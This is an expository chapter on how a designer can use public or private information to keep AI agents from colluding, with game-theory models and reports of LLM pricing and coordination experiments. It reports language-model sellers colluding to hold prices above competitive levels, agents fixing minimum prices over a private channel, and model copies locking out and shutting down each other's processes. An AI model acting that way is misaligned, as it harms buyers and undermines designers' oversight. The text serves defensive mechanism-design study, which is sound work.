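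A designer could find out which rule an agent follows by pairing it with a scripted rival in the two-seller market. After both have produced 4 units for a while, the rival moves to 3. An agent that copies the top earner stays at 4, one that chooses the best reply moves to 4.5, and one that matches its rival moves to 3. Matching is the worrying response, because two agents that both do it can gradually cut their output to the collusive level. Repeating the test with the rival's profits hidden would show whether seeing them changes the agent's response. Without such a test, publishing profits to two patient agents is unwise, because each can also work out the other's output from the figures.

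## Telling everyone publicly or each agent privately

A designer who releases information, such as the agents' profits, can announce it publicly or send it to each agent privately. Only a public announcement lets each agent know what the others have been told, which matters when an agent's best choice depends on what the others will do.

A fact is mutual knowledge when everyone knows it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* gives the example of students who each arrive knowing the instructor will be late. Each could still think nobody else knows. If someone announces the delay to the whole class, it becomes common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end.

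Robert Aumann defined common knowledge precisely in 1976. A fact is common knowledge if it holds in every situation you can reach from the actual one in any number of steps, where each step leads to a situation that some agent can't tell apart from the one before.

### How sure a seller has to be

Suppose each of the two sellers will either compete, producing 4 units throughout, or hold back, producing 3 until somebody produces 4 and then 4 for ever. It's easiest to count profits from the competitive 16. If both hold back, each gains 2 in every period, which is worth 2/(1 − δ). A seller that holds back alone loses 1 in the first period, and one that competes against a seller that holds back gains 4 once. A seller that gives probability p to the other holding back should do the same when

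p × 2/(1 − δ) − (1 − p) ≥ 4p, that is, when p ≥ (1 − δ)/(3δ − 1).

| Discount factor δ | Least confidence that makes holding back worthwhile |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 100% |
| 0.55 | 69% |
| 0.60 | 50% |
| 0.70 | 27% |
| 0.80 | 14% |
| 0.90 | 6% |

Public statements matter most when sellers are moderately patient, with δ from just above 0.5 to perhaps 0.7. In that range collusion is possible, but a seller needs a good reason to expect it. Below 0.5, nothing the designer says can make colluding worthwhile. At exactly 0.5, threats can sustain collusion only if each seller is certain the other will collude. At 0.9, a seller risks so little by trying that even a small chance of the other colluding is enough, so a public statement adds little.

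A designer can also use public statements to make sellers less confident that their rivals will hold back. Suppose the designer runs some of the rivals as scripts that always produce 4, and announces what share of rivals are scripts but not which ones. At δ = 0.55, holding back stops being worthwhile once more than 31% of rivals are scripts. At δ = 0.9 the threshold is 94%, so this method is impractical when sellers are patient.

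Experiments on people support the idea that this threshold matters. In Dal Bó and Fréchette's *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, people played many repeated prisoner's dilemmas with one of three levels of reward for cooperating. Each game continued after every round with probability ½ or ¾, which plays the role of δ. At ¾, the same kind of calculation gives a threshold of 81% for the lowest reward and 16% for the highest. Where cooperation could not be an equilibrium, it fell to low levels as people gained experience. But it didn't always become common where it could be one, even when the threshold was below one half.

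Dal Bó and Fréchette (2018) pooled many such experiments in a later survey, *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, and again found high rates of cooperation mainly where it stays worthwhile despite doubts about the other player. The folk theorem can't predict this. But most of this evidence comes from pairs of people with two choices each, and larger groups are probably harder to reassure. For example, a seller that needs to be 50% sure that all nine of its rivals will hold back must be about 93% sure of each, if it judges them independently.

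The calculation applies to agents that form expectations about one another, as people do and language models can. A Q-learning seller only learns what price to set when it receives a given public signal, without modeling what the other seller knows.

### Confirmations that never settle the matter

Rubinstein (1989), in *The Electronic Mail Game*, showed that private messages may fail to give sellers the confidence they need, even when almost every message arrives. His example also works in the two-seller market with δ at 0.6, where holding back requires 50% confidence.

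Suppose the market is equally likely to continue indefinitely or to close after one period, and only seller 1 learns which. If the market will continue, seller 1's computer automatically sends a message to seller 2's computer. Each computer then automatically confirms every message it receives, including confirmations, until a message gets lost. Each message has a 10% chance of getting lost. When the exchange stops, each seller sees how many messages its own computer sent and chooses whether to hold back.

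1. If the market will close, seller 1 competes, since there will be no later periods in which to gain from holding back.
2. If seller 2 receives nothing, there is a 91% chance that the market will close and a 9% chance that the message got lost. Holding back costs it 1 in the likely case and gains it at most 1 in the unlikely one, so it competes.
3. Suppose seller 1 knows that the market will continue but receives no confirmation. Either its message got lost, with probability 0.1, or the message arrived and the confirmation got lost, with probability 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. So there is a 53% chance that seller 2 heard nothing and will compete. Seller 1 can be at most 47% confident, and it competes too.
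4. If seller 2 has sent a confirmation but heard nothing more, there is again a 53% chance that its last message got lost. In that case seller 1 is in the position just described and will compete, so seller 2 competes.

The same reasoning applies after every further message. After a hundred messages, both sellers know that the market will continue, and each knows that the other knows, many times over, yet they still compete. A more reliable connection doesn't help, because a 1% chance of loss only lowers the 53% to 50.25%. The market's continuing is never common knowledge in Aumann's sense, because one can always step back, one lost message at a time, to a situation in which the market closes. *Faulty Communication* shows that the result also holds with more realistic message timing and with more than two players.

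Most people would surely hold back well before the hundredth message. The argument requires each seller to follow every step of the reasoning and to be sure that the other does too. It fails if a seller thinks the other might stop reasoning after a few steps, because that seller can then be more than 50% confident that the other will hold back.

Patient sellers can also collude despite the email problem. At δ = 0.9, a seller 2 that has heard nothing still sees a 9% chance that the market continues, more than the 6% it needs to justify holding back. If it expects seller 1 to hold back whenever the market continues, it should hold back without any message. With these numbers, the email problem prevents collusion only when δ is below about 0.61.

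In 1989, Dov Monderer and Dov Samet proposed a weaker standard than common knowledge that explains why a public notice works better. A fact is common p-belief if everyone thinks it has a probability of at least p, everyone thinks there is a probability of at least p that everyone thinks so, and so on. They showed that when p is close to 1, agents can behave almost as they would under common knowledge. Exchanging confirmations never produces common p-belief with p that high, because each seller always thinks it slightly more likely than not that its own last message got lost.

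Suppose the designer posts a single public notice that the market will continue, and each seller independently has a 95% chance of seeing it. A seller that has seen it is 95% sure that the other has too. If both have seen it, that fact is common 95%-belief. This is enough to support collusion at any δ above about 0.51, which no number of private confirmations can do.

Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels compared public and private signals in a laboratory experiment published in 2004. People chose between a safe payment and a risky option that paid only if enough of them chose it. How much it paid, and how many people it needed, depended on a random number. In some sessions everyone saw the number, while in others each person saw only a slightly inaccurate private estimate of it. In both cases, people mostly chose the risky option once the number they saw passed a cutoff. The cutoff was lower when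 everyone saw the same number, so they coordinated on the risky option more often. But people still coordinated with private estimates, although a strict reading of the email game might suggest they wouldn't. If holding back is treated as the risky option, the result suggests that private messages would make collusion rarer without ruling it out.

A designer that has to give competing sellers some fact, such as a new limit on prices, can therefore reduce the danger by sending it separately and not mentioning who else received it. The Alberta list had the opposite property, because every producer could see that its rivals could see it. The intermediary that hides booms also speaks publicly, which lets the sellers settle on the same price. (A designer can go further and send different agents different facts, which has effects of its own.)

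If the agents share the designer's goal, however, public instructions work better than private ones. For example, if two sellers both want to maximize total welfare and the designer privately tells each to produce 6 units, each has to guess whether the other was told the same.

### Relying too much on what everyone sees

Public information can do harm even when nobody is colluding. Morris and Shin (2002), in *Social Value of Public Information*, study many agents that each try to match an unknown number θ, such as next month's demand. Each agent also gains from being closer than others to what everyone else chooses, like a speculator who tries to guess what other speculators will think. These gains are offset by other agents' losses, so total welfare depends only on how close the agents' choices are to θ.

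Let r, between 0 and 1, be the weight that each agent puts on matching the others. Its best choice is then

(1 − r) × its estimate of θ + r × its estimate of the average choice.

Each agent sees a public signal y and a private signal x, both equal to θ plus a random error. Their precisions, α for the public signal and β for the private one, are 1 divided by the variance of the error. An agent that cared only about θ would give the public signal a weight of α/(α + β). In the equilibrium that Morris and Shin derive, the weight is

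α/(α + β(1 − r)),

which is larger. The public signal helps predict what the others will choose as well as θ, because they all see it too. Suppose the two signals are equally precise, and an agent sees a public 10 and a private 20. Its estimate of θ is 15. Its estimate of the others' average estimate is 12.5, since they too will be averaging the public 10 with something around 15. Its estimate of *their* estimate of the average is 11.25, and further steps bring it ever closer to 10.

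The private errors mostly cancel out across agents, but an error in the public signal moves everyone in the same direction. The average squared distance from θ, which is the loss to society, comes to

(α + β(1 − r)²)/(α + β(1 − r))².

The table shows the result for r = ¾, with the private precision β set to 1.

| Public precision α | Weight agents give the public signal | Weight if they cared only about θ | Loss to society | Loss if they cared only about θ |
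|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1/8 | 33% | 11% | 1.33 | 0.89 |
| 1/2 | 67% | 33% | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 80% | 50% | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 94% | 80% | 0.22 | 0.20 |

A poor public signal is worse than none here, because agents give a third of the weight to something that merits a ninth. Morris and Shin show that making the public signal slightly more precise does harm exactly when

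α/β < (2r − 1)(1 − r).

This requires r to be above one half. Better private information always helps in the model, and so does better public information if agents have no private information to neglect.

Many readers took this as a case for central banks to say less. In a comment on the paper, Svensson (2006) pointed out that the condition rarely holds. The right-hand side peaks at 1/8, when r = ¾. For the condition to hold, the public signal would therefore have to be less than an eighth as precise as what a single agent knows on its own, which is implausible for a central bank with a large research staff. Svensson also found that a public signal is better than none whenever its precision is above (2r − 1)β, so one that is as precise as the private signals always helps.

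Morris, Shin and Tong accepted both conclusions in a reply, but noted that disclosure still requires a fairly precise public signal when r is close to 1. At r = 0.95, the public signal has to be at least 90% as precise as the private ones. They also showed that a more accurate announcement can do more harm if it repeats a mistake that agents already share. In one case of their two-agent example, with r at one half, an announcement with an error variance of 1 leaves a loss of 0.35. An announcement with a variance of ½ leaves a loss of 0.39, because part of its error is also in both agents' private signals. If the announcement contains less of that shared error, the loss falls to 0.20.

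This exception could matter for AI agents, which often run on the same model and so may share its mistakes. If a designer used that model to write a market forecast and sent it to all of them, the forecast would repeat the agents' own errors and give them added authority. Nobody appears to have measured how large this effect is.

Other papers have found that Morris and Shin's warning holds more widely than Svensson's reply suggests. James and Lawler (2007), in *Optimal Policy Intervention and the Social Value of Public Information*, conclude that the warning becomes considerably stronger when the authority can also act on the economy directly. Murayama (2025) extends the warning to networks, where an agent at the edge may withhold its information because the agents at the centre would overreact to it.

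### How much coordination is worth having

Whether agents rely too heavily on a public signal depends on whether matching one another benefits the group. Angeletos and Pavan (2006), in *Efficient Use of Information and Social Value of Information*, give a general test for this. Here r is how strongly an agent's best choice follows the average choice, and it can be negative if agents gain from doing the opposite of the others. r* is the value a planner would give the agents so that they used their information in the best way for the group. Agents give public information too much weight if r is above r* and too little if r is below it.

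In Morris and Shin's contest, r* is zero because matching the others has no social value. Angeletos and Pavan contrast this with a new industry in which each firm's investment makes the others' more profitable. Firms want to invest when others do, but they ignore the benefit they bring to the others, so r* is twice r. More public information always helps there, even though it makes total investment swing more with any error in that information.

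The test is this simple only if fully informed agents would do the right thing. If they wouldn't, more accurate information of any kind may bring them closer to the wrong outcome. For example, a better forecast can help colluding sellers find the monopoly price.

Angeletos and Pavan also apply the test to large markets of competing firms, with the firms' total profit as the goal. When firms set prices, more precise public information raises their profits. When they choose quantities, more precise private information always raises profits, but more precise public information can lower them. So price-setting firms may have reason to want shared market data even if they don't intend to collude. A designer working for buyers would have to redo the calculation with the buyers' gains as the goal.

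That is easy to do for two competing sellers. Suppose the 12 in the two-seller quantity market is instead equally likely to be 10 or 14, and the sellers can get a forecast that is right 80% of the time.

| Forecast | Output after a forecast of high or low demand | Profit of each seller | Consumer surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 16.00 | 32.00 |
| One forecast that both see | 4.40 or 3.60 | 16.16 | 32.32 |
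| A separate forecast for each | 4.51 or 3.49 | 16.26 | 32.35 |

Both sides do slightly better with separate forecasts. Two independent forecasts give more information than one, and when one is wrong, the sellers don't both make the same mistake. The gains are small, but concern about collusion is also a reason to keep the forecasts separate, and in this market the designer gives up nothing by doing so.

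### What language models do with shared knowledge

Telling an agent who it is playing against is one way to change what it expects of the others. If two sellers run on the same model with the same instructions, each has some reason to think the other will do as it does. That could give a seller the 50% confidence it needs at δ = 0.6.

*The AI in the Mirror* (Long and Teplica, 2025) tested this kind of information in a 20-round game. In each round, two models received 10 points each and chose how many to put into a common fund. The fund grew by 60% and the two shared it equally, so a contributed point returned 0.8 to each. GPT-4o played Claude Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 Maverick played Qwen3. Half the time the researchers told each model that it was playing "another AI agent", and half the time they told it, falsely, that it was playing itself. They also told each model to put collective welfare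 first, told it to put its own payoff first, or gave it neither instruction.

They then repeated the experiment with reworded instructions, without asking the models for their reasoning or reminding them every round who the opponent was. The table shows how many more points per round a model contributed when told it was playing itself, in games where both models had the same kind of instruction.

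| | Collective, original | Neutral, original | Selfish, original | Collective, reworded | Neutral, reworded | Selfish, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −2.25 | +0.51 | +2.98 | −0.47 | +0.30 | +0.15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.44 | +0.47 | +3.25 | −0.26 | +0.18 | +0.53 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −1.10 | +0.19 | +1.96 | +0.35 | −0.17 | −0.47 |
| Qwen3 | −2.83 | +0.11 | +2.64 | −0.08 | −0.40 | −0.63 |

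With the original wording, models told to be selfish cooperated much more when they thought they were playing themselves, which should concern a designer worried about collusion. Models given the collective instruction cooperated less when they thought so. These differences mostly disappeared with the new wording, and for two of the models the effect under the selfish instruction reversed. The repeated reminders may have caused some of the original effect by making the models suspicious. In one game, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote that it had received its seventh reminder.

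Long and Teplica also ran games in which four copies of a model actually played one another. Claude Sonnet 4 with the collective instruction contributed up to about 2.5 points more per round when it was told this, and so did Qwen3 with the selfish instruction. GPT-4o showed no significant difference. Telling a model who its opponents are can evidently affect cooperation, but a designer could not predict the direction from the model or the goal.

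The experiment is only a partial test of common knowledge, because the researchers never told a model whether its opponent had received the same information. *Beyond Sally-Anne* (2026) varies whether two models share the same information and know that they do. The models, one playing a tailor and the other a surgeon, have to choose the same word from "bicycle", "scalpel", "fabric" and "stitches" without communicating. In one version, each knows who the other is and that both know it, so "stitches", which suits both trades, is the natural choice. In the other version, the tailor knows about the surgeon, but the surgeon doesn't know who the tailor is. The tailor should then probably choose "scalpel", because a surgeon with no other clue would pick it. Researchers could use the same design in the two-seller market by adding or removing a sentence saying that the rival had received the message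 too.

Knowing that the other agent is a copy seems to help only with some kinds of coordination. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) reports that this knowledge helps in games where both agents should do the same thing and can hurt in games where they should do different things, because two copies that reason alike have no way to decide who does what. The advantage in matching games also didn't carry over from pairs to teams, where the models did worse than the equilibrium benchmark. Two copies may find it easier to limit themselves to 3 units each than to take turns producing 4 or to divide a market.

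*Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026) cites a finding by Hayler and colleagues that leading models coordinate well with copies of themselves on a first meeting but poorly with other models. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026), agents described the convention they had chosen as the only natural one, but coordination got worse when two instances of the same model had different roles. A public statement that names a convention would be most useful to agents that differ in model or role, whether they are working for or against the designer.

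Models also seem to need to be told that they share knowledge. *Beneath the Surface* (2026) gave two copies of a model the same set of stories before a clue-giving game with two outsiders. When the researchers told the copies which other player knew the stories, the stronger models used them to give clues that were less obvious to the outsiders. In a further test, no one told Gemini-2.5-Pro and GPT-5 that they had stories in common, and neither showed much sign of working it out. With models like these, sending every seller the same private message would probably not create the confidence that a public notice would. But both models date from 2025, and a more capable model that finds a general-sounding notice in its instructions may well guess that its rivals have read it too.

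## Giving agents different information on purpose

Private messages leave each agent unsure what the others know. A designer can use that uncertainty by sending agents different facts, chosen so that each agent's best response is the one the designer wants. The designer doesn't have to lie, and the agents can know the exact rule for choosing the messages, as long as they don't know which messages the others got.

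### Recommendations worth obeying

Economists call this information design. In *Information Design*, Bergemann and Morris (2019) start from the premise that a message matters only through what the agent does after reading it. The designer can therefore replace every message with a private recommendation, such as "produce 4", as long as the agent finds it worth following.

For two sellers, let θ be the market state and ψ(θ) its probability. Let σ(a₁, a₂ | θ) be the probability that the designer recommends a₁ to seller 1 and a₂ to seller 2 in that state, and let u₁ be seller 1's profit. Seller 1 obeys the recommendation a₁ if, for every alternative a′₁,

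Σ ψ(θ) × σ(a₁, a₂ | θ) × [u₁(a₁, a₂, θ) − u₁(a′₁, a₂, θ)] ≥ 0,

where the sum covers every state and every recommendation that seller 2 might have received. This is the obedience constraint. The seller considers everything that could be true given its own recommendation, and checks that no other action would earn more on average.

If the two-seller market in which each seller produces 3 or 4 meets only once, an intermediary cannot use private messages to persuade a seller to produce 3. When the other seller produces 3, a seller told to produce 3 earns 18 by obeying and 20 by producing 4, so the bracket is 18 − 20 = −2. When the other seller produces 4, the bracket is 15 − 16 = −1. The sum is therefore negative whatever the probabilities, and an intermediary that wanted to run a cartel this way would also need repeated play.

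Messages have more influence when the sellers are uncertain about demand. Suppose the 12 in the profit formula is equally likely to be 12 (strong demand) or 7 (weak demand). If the other seller produces 3, a seller that produces 4 instead of 3 gains 2 when demand is strong and loses 3 when it is weak. If the other produces 4, the gain is 1 and the loss is 4. Producing 4 lowers expected profit in both cases, so sellers that don't know whether demand is strong or weak both produce 3.

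A designer that wants more output can recommend 4 to both sellers whenever demand is strong, and sometimes when it is weak. If it always gives both the same recommendation, and recommends 4 in a share r of weak markets, the sellers obey only if ½ × 1 − ½ × r × 4 ≥ 0, so r can be at most ¼. The designer can do better by never recommending 4 to both sellers in a weak market. Suppose it recommends 4 to seller 1 alone in a share s of weak markets, and to seller 2 alone in an equal share. A seller told to produce 4 in a weak market then loses 3 rather than 4 by obeying, because its rival produces 3. The sellers now obey only if ½ × 1 − ½ × s × 3 ≥ 0, so s can be at most ⅓.

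| What the sellers learn | Average total output, strong demand | Average total output, weak demand | Average consumer surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 | 6 | 18.0 |
| The state of demand | 8 | 6 | 25.0 |
| The same recommendation for both | 8 | 6.5 | 26.8 |
| Separate recommendations | 8 | 6.67 | 27.2 |

Separate recommendations work better here because each seller wants to produce less when the other produces more. Bergemann and Morris show that a public recommendation would work better if each agent's action made the other's more worthwhile, as when two firms invest in a new industry. The designer has less influence over agents that have their own information. For example, a seller that already knew demand was weak would never produce 4.

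Bergemann and Morris's main analysis assumes that the designer can choose which equilibrium the agents play when there are several. That is too optimistic for a designer trying to stop collusion. When sellers meet repeatedly at δ = 0.55, a recommendation always to produce 4 passes the test, because 4 is the best reply to 4. But the sellers can also ignore it and both produce only 3. Bergemann and Morris also discuss a stricter version of the problem, in which the designer has to plan for the equilibrium that is worst for it.

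### Hidden ranks

Halac, Lipnowski and Rappoport (2020), in *Rank Uncertainty in Organizations*, apply that stricter standard to a firm that wants its workers to put in effort. In a version of their example, two workers each have a task, and the project succeeds only if both complete theirs. A worker who puts in effort always completes the task, at a personal cost of 1, while one who shirks completes it half the time. The firm sees only whether the project succeeded, so it promises each worker a bonus for success.

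A worker needs a bonus of 2 if sure that the other will work, but 4 if expecting the other to shirk, because the project will then probably fail anyway. If the firm offers each worker 2, both may work, but both may also shirk, each expecting the other to. To rule that out with public contracts, the firm has to offer one worker 4, so that this worker works regardless, and the other 2, for a total of 6.

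A worker who thinks the other is equally likely to work or shirk needs a bonus of only 2.67. The firm can exploit this by keeping the workers' positions secret. It draws a number between 1 and some maximum, tells it to one worker chosen at random, and tells the other the next number up. A worker who hears 1 gets a bonus of 4 and works whatever the other does. A worker who hears 2 knows that the other is equally likely to have heard 1 or 3. Since a worker who hears 1 always works, the other will work at least half the time, and a bonus just above 2.67 is enough. The same then holds for a worker who hears 3, and so on. If the range of numbers is large, the firm almost never has to pay 4, and its total cost falls towards 5.33.

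Paying one worker more to reassure the other is wasteful, because added confidence helps most when a worker has little of it. Secrecy lets the workers reassure each other equally, so the best secret scheme gives two equally good workers the same bonus, while the best public scheme pays them differently.

A designer can use the same construction against collusion. In the repeated two-seller market at δ = 0.55, a seller holds back only if it is at least 69% sure that its rival will too. Suppose the designer hands out numbers from 1 upwards in the same way, and promises a seller that hears "1" a single payment of 0.5 for producing 4. Successful collusion is worth 4.44 more than competing throughout, but cheating on a rival that holds back is now worth 4.5 more, so this seller competes. A seller that hears "2" gets no payment, but it can be at most 50% sure that its rival will hold back, so it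 competes too. The same reasoning applies to each higher number. If the designer draws from 1 to 10, it makes the payment in one market out of ten, and every seller competes.

Halac and colleagues don't consider this use. It resembles Rubinstein's email game and has the same weakness. A seller that hears "8" competes only if it follows the argument through eight steps and trusts its rival to do the same. The scheme also stops working once δ passes 0.6, because sellers will then hold back when the odds are even.

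### Inspectors with secret pay

Uncertainty can also protect whoever checks the agents' work. *Making Corruption Harder* (Ortner and Chassang, 2017) analyses a model in which a firm can break a rule and then bribe the inspector to destroy the evidence. Suppose breaking the rule gains the firm 4, and a report by the inspector costs it 10. If the inspector lies, the designer finds out half the time and withholds the inspector's wage.

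An inspector who earns w therefore risks w/2 by lying, and accepts any bribe above that. To deter the firm, the bribe has to cost it at least the 4 it gained, so a fixed wage must be 8. Without bribery, the designer wouldn't need to pay extra for honest reports.

Now suppose the designer secretly pays 60% of inspectors nothing extra and the other 40% a wage of 8. The firm knows these shares but not which kind of inspector it has. It can offer a tiny bribe, which succeeds 60% of the time and leaves it with an expected fine of 4, or it can offer slightly more than 4, which every inspector accepts. Either option costs the firm at least the 4 it stood to gain. The average wage falls from 8 to 3.2, and a finer spread of wages between 0 and 8 would lower it to 1.87.

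The wages must be hidden from the firm. If the firm could see them, it would bribe the unpaid inspectors for almost nothing and pay the others 4. Its bribes would average 1.6, so breaking the rule would be profitable again.

Random pay is not always an improvement, though. Inspectors may already differ in their reluctance to take bribes, in ways the firm can't observe. Ortner and Chassang prove that if strong reluctance is more common than weak reluctance over the whole range of bribes the firm might pay, a fixed wage deters more crime for the same money. In that case, randomizing pay makes the lower-paid inspectors easier to bribe by more than it makes the higher-paid ones harder to bribe.

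A designer rarely knows how reluctance is distributed, but it can learn from its own records how to adjust the mix of wages. Suppose most inspectors earn a medium wage, and a few earn a low or high wage equally far from it. If the medium group reports violations in 5% of cases, and the low and high groups report them in 4% and 8%, the low and high groups average 6%. Because this is above 5%, moving some inspectors from the medium wage to the low and high wages would reduce crime. Comparing total reports before and after a policy change is much less reliable, because a fall could mean either less crime or more bribery.

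Some employees will think a wage lottery is unfair. Ortner and Chassang suggest varying how closely the designer watches each inspector instead, since honest inspectors lose nothing from this. They cite a New York operation in which police officers posed as electrical inspectors and arrested contractors who offered them bribes. A developer who uses one AI agent to check another could similarly re-examine some of the checker's decisions much more often than others, without telling either agent which. Whether this would deter the agents from colluding depends on how they respond to the risk of losing a reward, a response that Ortner and Chassang assume in their model.

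### What an overseer should know

An overseer that knows a lot about an agent can give the designer better advice, but it can also sell that advice to the agent. In *Collusion and delegation under information control*, Asseyer (2020) asks how much the designer should let the overseer learn.

In his example, a public buyer wants one item, worth 2.5 to it, from a supplier whose cost is 1, 2 or 3, each equally likely. Without advice, the buyer's best offer is a price of 1, which the supplier accepts a third of the time, for an average gain of ½. An honest overseer who knew the cost could raise the average gain to ⅔ by setting the price equal to the cost when it is 1 or 2, and not buying when it is 3. But a corrupt overseer would always set the highest price the buyer allows and share the proceeds with the supplier, so the buyer would be no better off than without advice.

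Suppose instead that the overseer learns only whether the cost is 2. If it isn't, the overseer thinks 1 and 3 are equally likely. The buyer lets the overseer choose the price, pays 2 in total for the item, and lets the overseer keep whatever the supplier doesn't get. If the supplier refuses, the overseer owes the buyer 1.

When the cost is 2, the overseer offers 2 and breaks even. Otherwise it offers 1, and it breaks even on average because it earns 1 if the cost is 1 and loses 1 if the cost is 3. The two have nothing to gain from a higher price, because it would come out of the overseer's share. The buyer gets the full ⅔. This is possible because the overseer can't tell a cost of 1 from a cost of 3. If it knew that the cost was 3, it would turn down the contract.

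The overseer must be able to bear a loss of 1. Asseyer shows that a partly informed overseer is best whenever it can bear any loss. If it can bear only a small loss and the item is very valuable, the buyer should also deal directly with the supplier instead of leaving everything to the overseer.

Paying an inspector a random wage and keeping it secret from the firm doesn't reduce the information the designer gets, but withholding information from the overseer makes its advice less useful. Asseyer suggests a balance for procurement, in which the overseer sees the details of the project but not the supplier's past performance. A developer might likewise give a checking agent full information about the task but little about the agent that did it.

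### Language-model sellers with unequal data

In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Jussi Keppo, Yuze Li, Gerry Tsoukalas and Nuo Yuan tested how unequal information affects language-model sellers. They used a 32-billion-parameter version of the open model DeepSeek-R1 in the price market of Calvano and colleagues, where the competitive price is about 1.47. Each agent was told to maximize long-run profit with a discount factor of δ = 0.95, and saw its own prices, sales and profits for up to 100 past rounds. They ran each condition ten times. A run ended once the two prices had stayed within 5% of each other for 100 rounds, or after 1,000 rounds.

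When both agents also saw each other's past prices, they charged 1.80 on average, 22% above the competitive price. When only one of them did, the average fell to 1.58, or 7% above the competitive price. On the 0-to-1 price index, the average fell from about 0.7 to 0.2.

In one run, for example, the agent without price data chose 1.60 early on and stayed there, explaining that it was being cautious because it lacked data on its rival. The informed agent raised its price to 1.65 and got no response. It then noticed that its rival never reacted to anything, and settled at 1.55 to take some of the rival's customers.

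Keppo and colleagues had predicted this from a simple model in which a seller's cheating goes unnoticed some of the time. If the rival detects it with probability ρ, and detection ends collusion for good, the condition in the two-seller quantity market is

δ ≥ 1/(1 + ρ).

This is the price-war threshold from the theory of noisy monitoring, assuming no false alarms. It is 0.5 when the rival always notices cheating and 0.67 when it notices half the time. The well-informed seller is the one tempted to cheat, because its rival can't see what it is doing.

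The experiment fits the direction of this prediction but not its size. At δ = 0.95, the formula allows collusion as long as the rival notices about one cheat in 19. Demand in the experiment didn't vary at random, so the uninformed agent could have detected cheating from its own sales alone, which fell whenever its rival undercut it. A more capable agent might have done so. No treatment hid prices from both agents, so the results can't separate the effect of unequal data from the effect of less data. Bichler and colleagues hid prices from both sellers and found that this lowered prices, but they used a different model and prompt.

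The table shows the other treatments and a smaller set of five runs each with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. All figures are relative to 1.47, and a "patient" seller has δ = 0.95.

| Sellers | DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Two patient, equal data | +22% | +57% |
| Two patient, unequal data | +7% | +42% |
| One patient, one that values only current profit | +10% | +36% |
| Two that value only current profit | 0% | −29% |
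| Three patient | +36% | – |
| Four patient | +11% | – |
| Five patient | +3% | – |
| One patient, one Q-learning seller that has stopped learning | +2% | – |
| One patient, one Q-learning seller that is still learning | +8% | – |
| Two patient, one a smaller model | +21% | – |

Pairs that included a Q-learning seller never settled on a stable price. The language model tried to keep its price steady, but its rival's price kept jumping, and the language model eventually followed it down. Using a smaller, 14-billion-parameter model for one seller barely changed the price, though the pair took more than twice as long to settle. In the run the researchers describe, the larger model set a price and the smaller one gradually learned to follow it.

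The figures for larger markets understate the markups, because competition among more sellers would bring the price below 1.47. The same demand formula gives competitive prices of about 1.37 for three sellers, 1.33 for four and 1.31 for five. Relative to these prices, the markups are about 46%, 23% and 15%. Three sellers charged 2.00, the price a monopolist selling all three products would charge. Adding sellers made collusion harder, but even five sellers didn't lower prices to the competitive level within 1,000 rounds.

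Unequal data lowered the GPT-5-mini sellers' prices but greatly raised their profits, so the results are less encouraging for a designer than the price drop suggests. With equal data, these sellers charged 2.31, well above the monopoly price of about 1.92, and so lost a lot of sales. With unequal data they charged 2.09, still above the monopoly price but much closer to it. If both sellers charged the average price, the demand formula implies that their profit index rose from about 0.14 to 0.83.

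Keppo and colleagues also told GPT-5-mini sellers to avoid collusion, without saying how. The price fell to 1.04, barely above the unit cost of 1, when sellers had equal data, but only to 1.44 when they had unequal data. So under that instruction, withholding one seller's data left buyers paying more.

### What ignorance costs the designer

Agents that lack facts also do worse at the designer's task. Anthropic measured this with "hidden profile" tasks, which psychologists have long used to study group decisions. Four agents choose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. Every agent sees the facts that favour the worse option, but the facts that favour the better one are split among the four agents.

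Suppose all four agents know the same three points in favour of candidate A, and each also knows a different point in favour of B. Each agent then knows more points for A, although the group as a whole has four for B and three for A. To choose correctly, each agent has to mention the point that only it knows, and the others have to give these new points enough weight to change their minds.

Anthropic ran 400 episodes with each model and let the agents discuss the choice before voting. A majority voted for the better option in about 85% of episodes with Claude Mythos 5, but in only 17% to 36% with the other models, which is worse than tossing a coin. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time, so the models could do the reasoning. The groups failed because agents either didn't share what they knew or gave in to the apparent consensus. Anthropic says groups of people make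 the same mistake.

These agents had the same goal and could talk freely, so the results are a warning to designers who split up information as a precaution. When agents have no reason to collude, splitting facts among them can turn an easy decision into one they usually get wrong.

Keeping agents ignorant of one another's instructions can also do harm. In another experiment, Anthropic told three copies of a model to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, without telling any of them about the others. The copies soon assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose, and began to lock each other out and shut down each other's processes. With Mythos 5, 98% of the 120 runs ended in a truce, but in most runs with two older models, the conflict ended by force or not at all. A sentence telling each agent about the others' assignments might have prevented much of this,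 although their goals would still have conflicted.

A designer can limit these drawbacks by hiding only the information agents would need to coordinate against the designer. Sellers need to know their own costs and sales to set sensible prices, but not each rival's past prices. Agents working together on one project usually have no outsider to exploit, so the case for hiding information from them is much weaker.

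### Keeping the scheme secret and credible

All these schemes depend on the designer sticking to its announced rule once the agents believe it. In the example with strong and weak demand, a designer that wanted more output would be tempted to recommend 4 to both sellers every time. The sellers would soon learn to ignore the recommendation and return to producing 3, and consumer surplus would fall from 27.2 to 18. Likewise, once firms believe that 40% of inspectors earn 8, the designer can save money by paying none of them that wage. Ortner and Chassang suggest fixing the total wage budget in advance, which removes that temptation. A platform that runs software agents could also let an auditor check the program that draws the messages, without revealing the individual draws to the agents.

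The agents may also tell one another what they know, and this matters more if they can prove it. An inspector with no extra pay would gain by claiming to earn 8, because the firm would then offer a larger bribe. The firm therefore can't rely on what inspectors say, but it could rely on a payslip. Halac and colleagues show that if workers can prove the terms of their contracts, secrecy no longer saves their employer anything. The paper offers this as one possible reason that many American employers forbid staff to discuss their pay.

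Sellers have a stronger motive to share information than inspectors do, because both sellers gain if the uninformed one can see its rival's prices. The agents that fixed minimum prices over a private channel in Anthropic's pricing game would probably have been willing to exchange price histories too. A designer who gives sellers unequal data therefore also has to control their communication.

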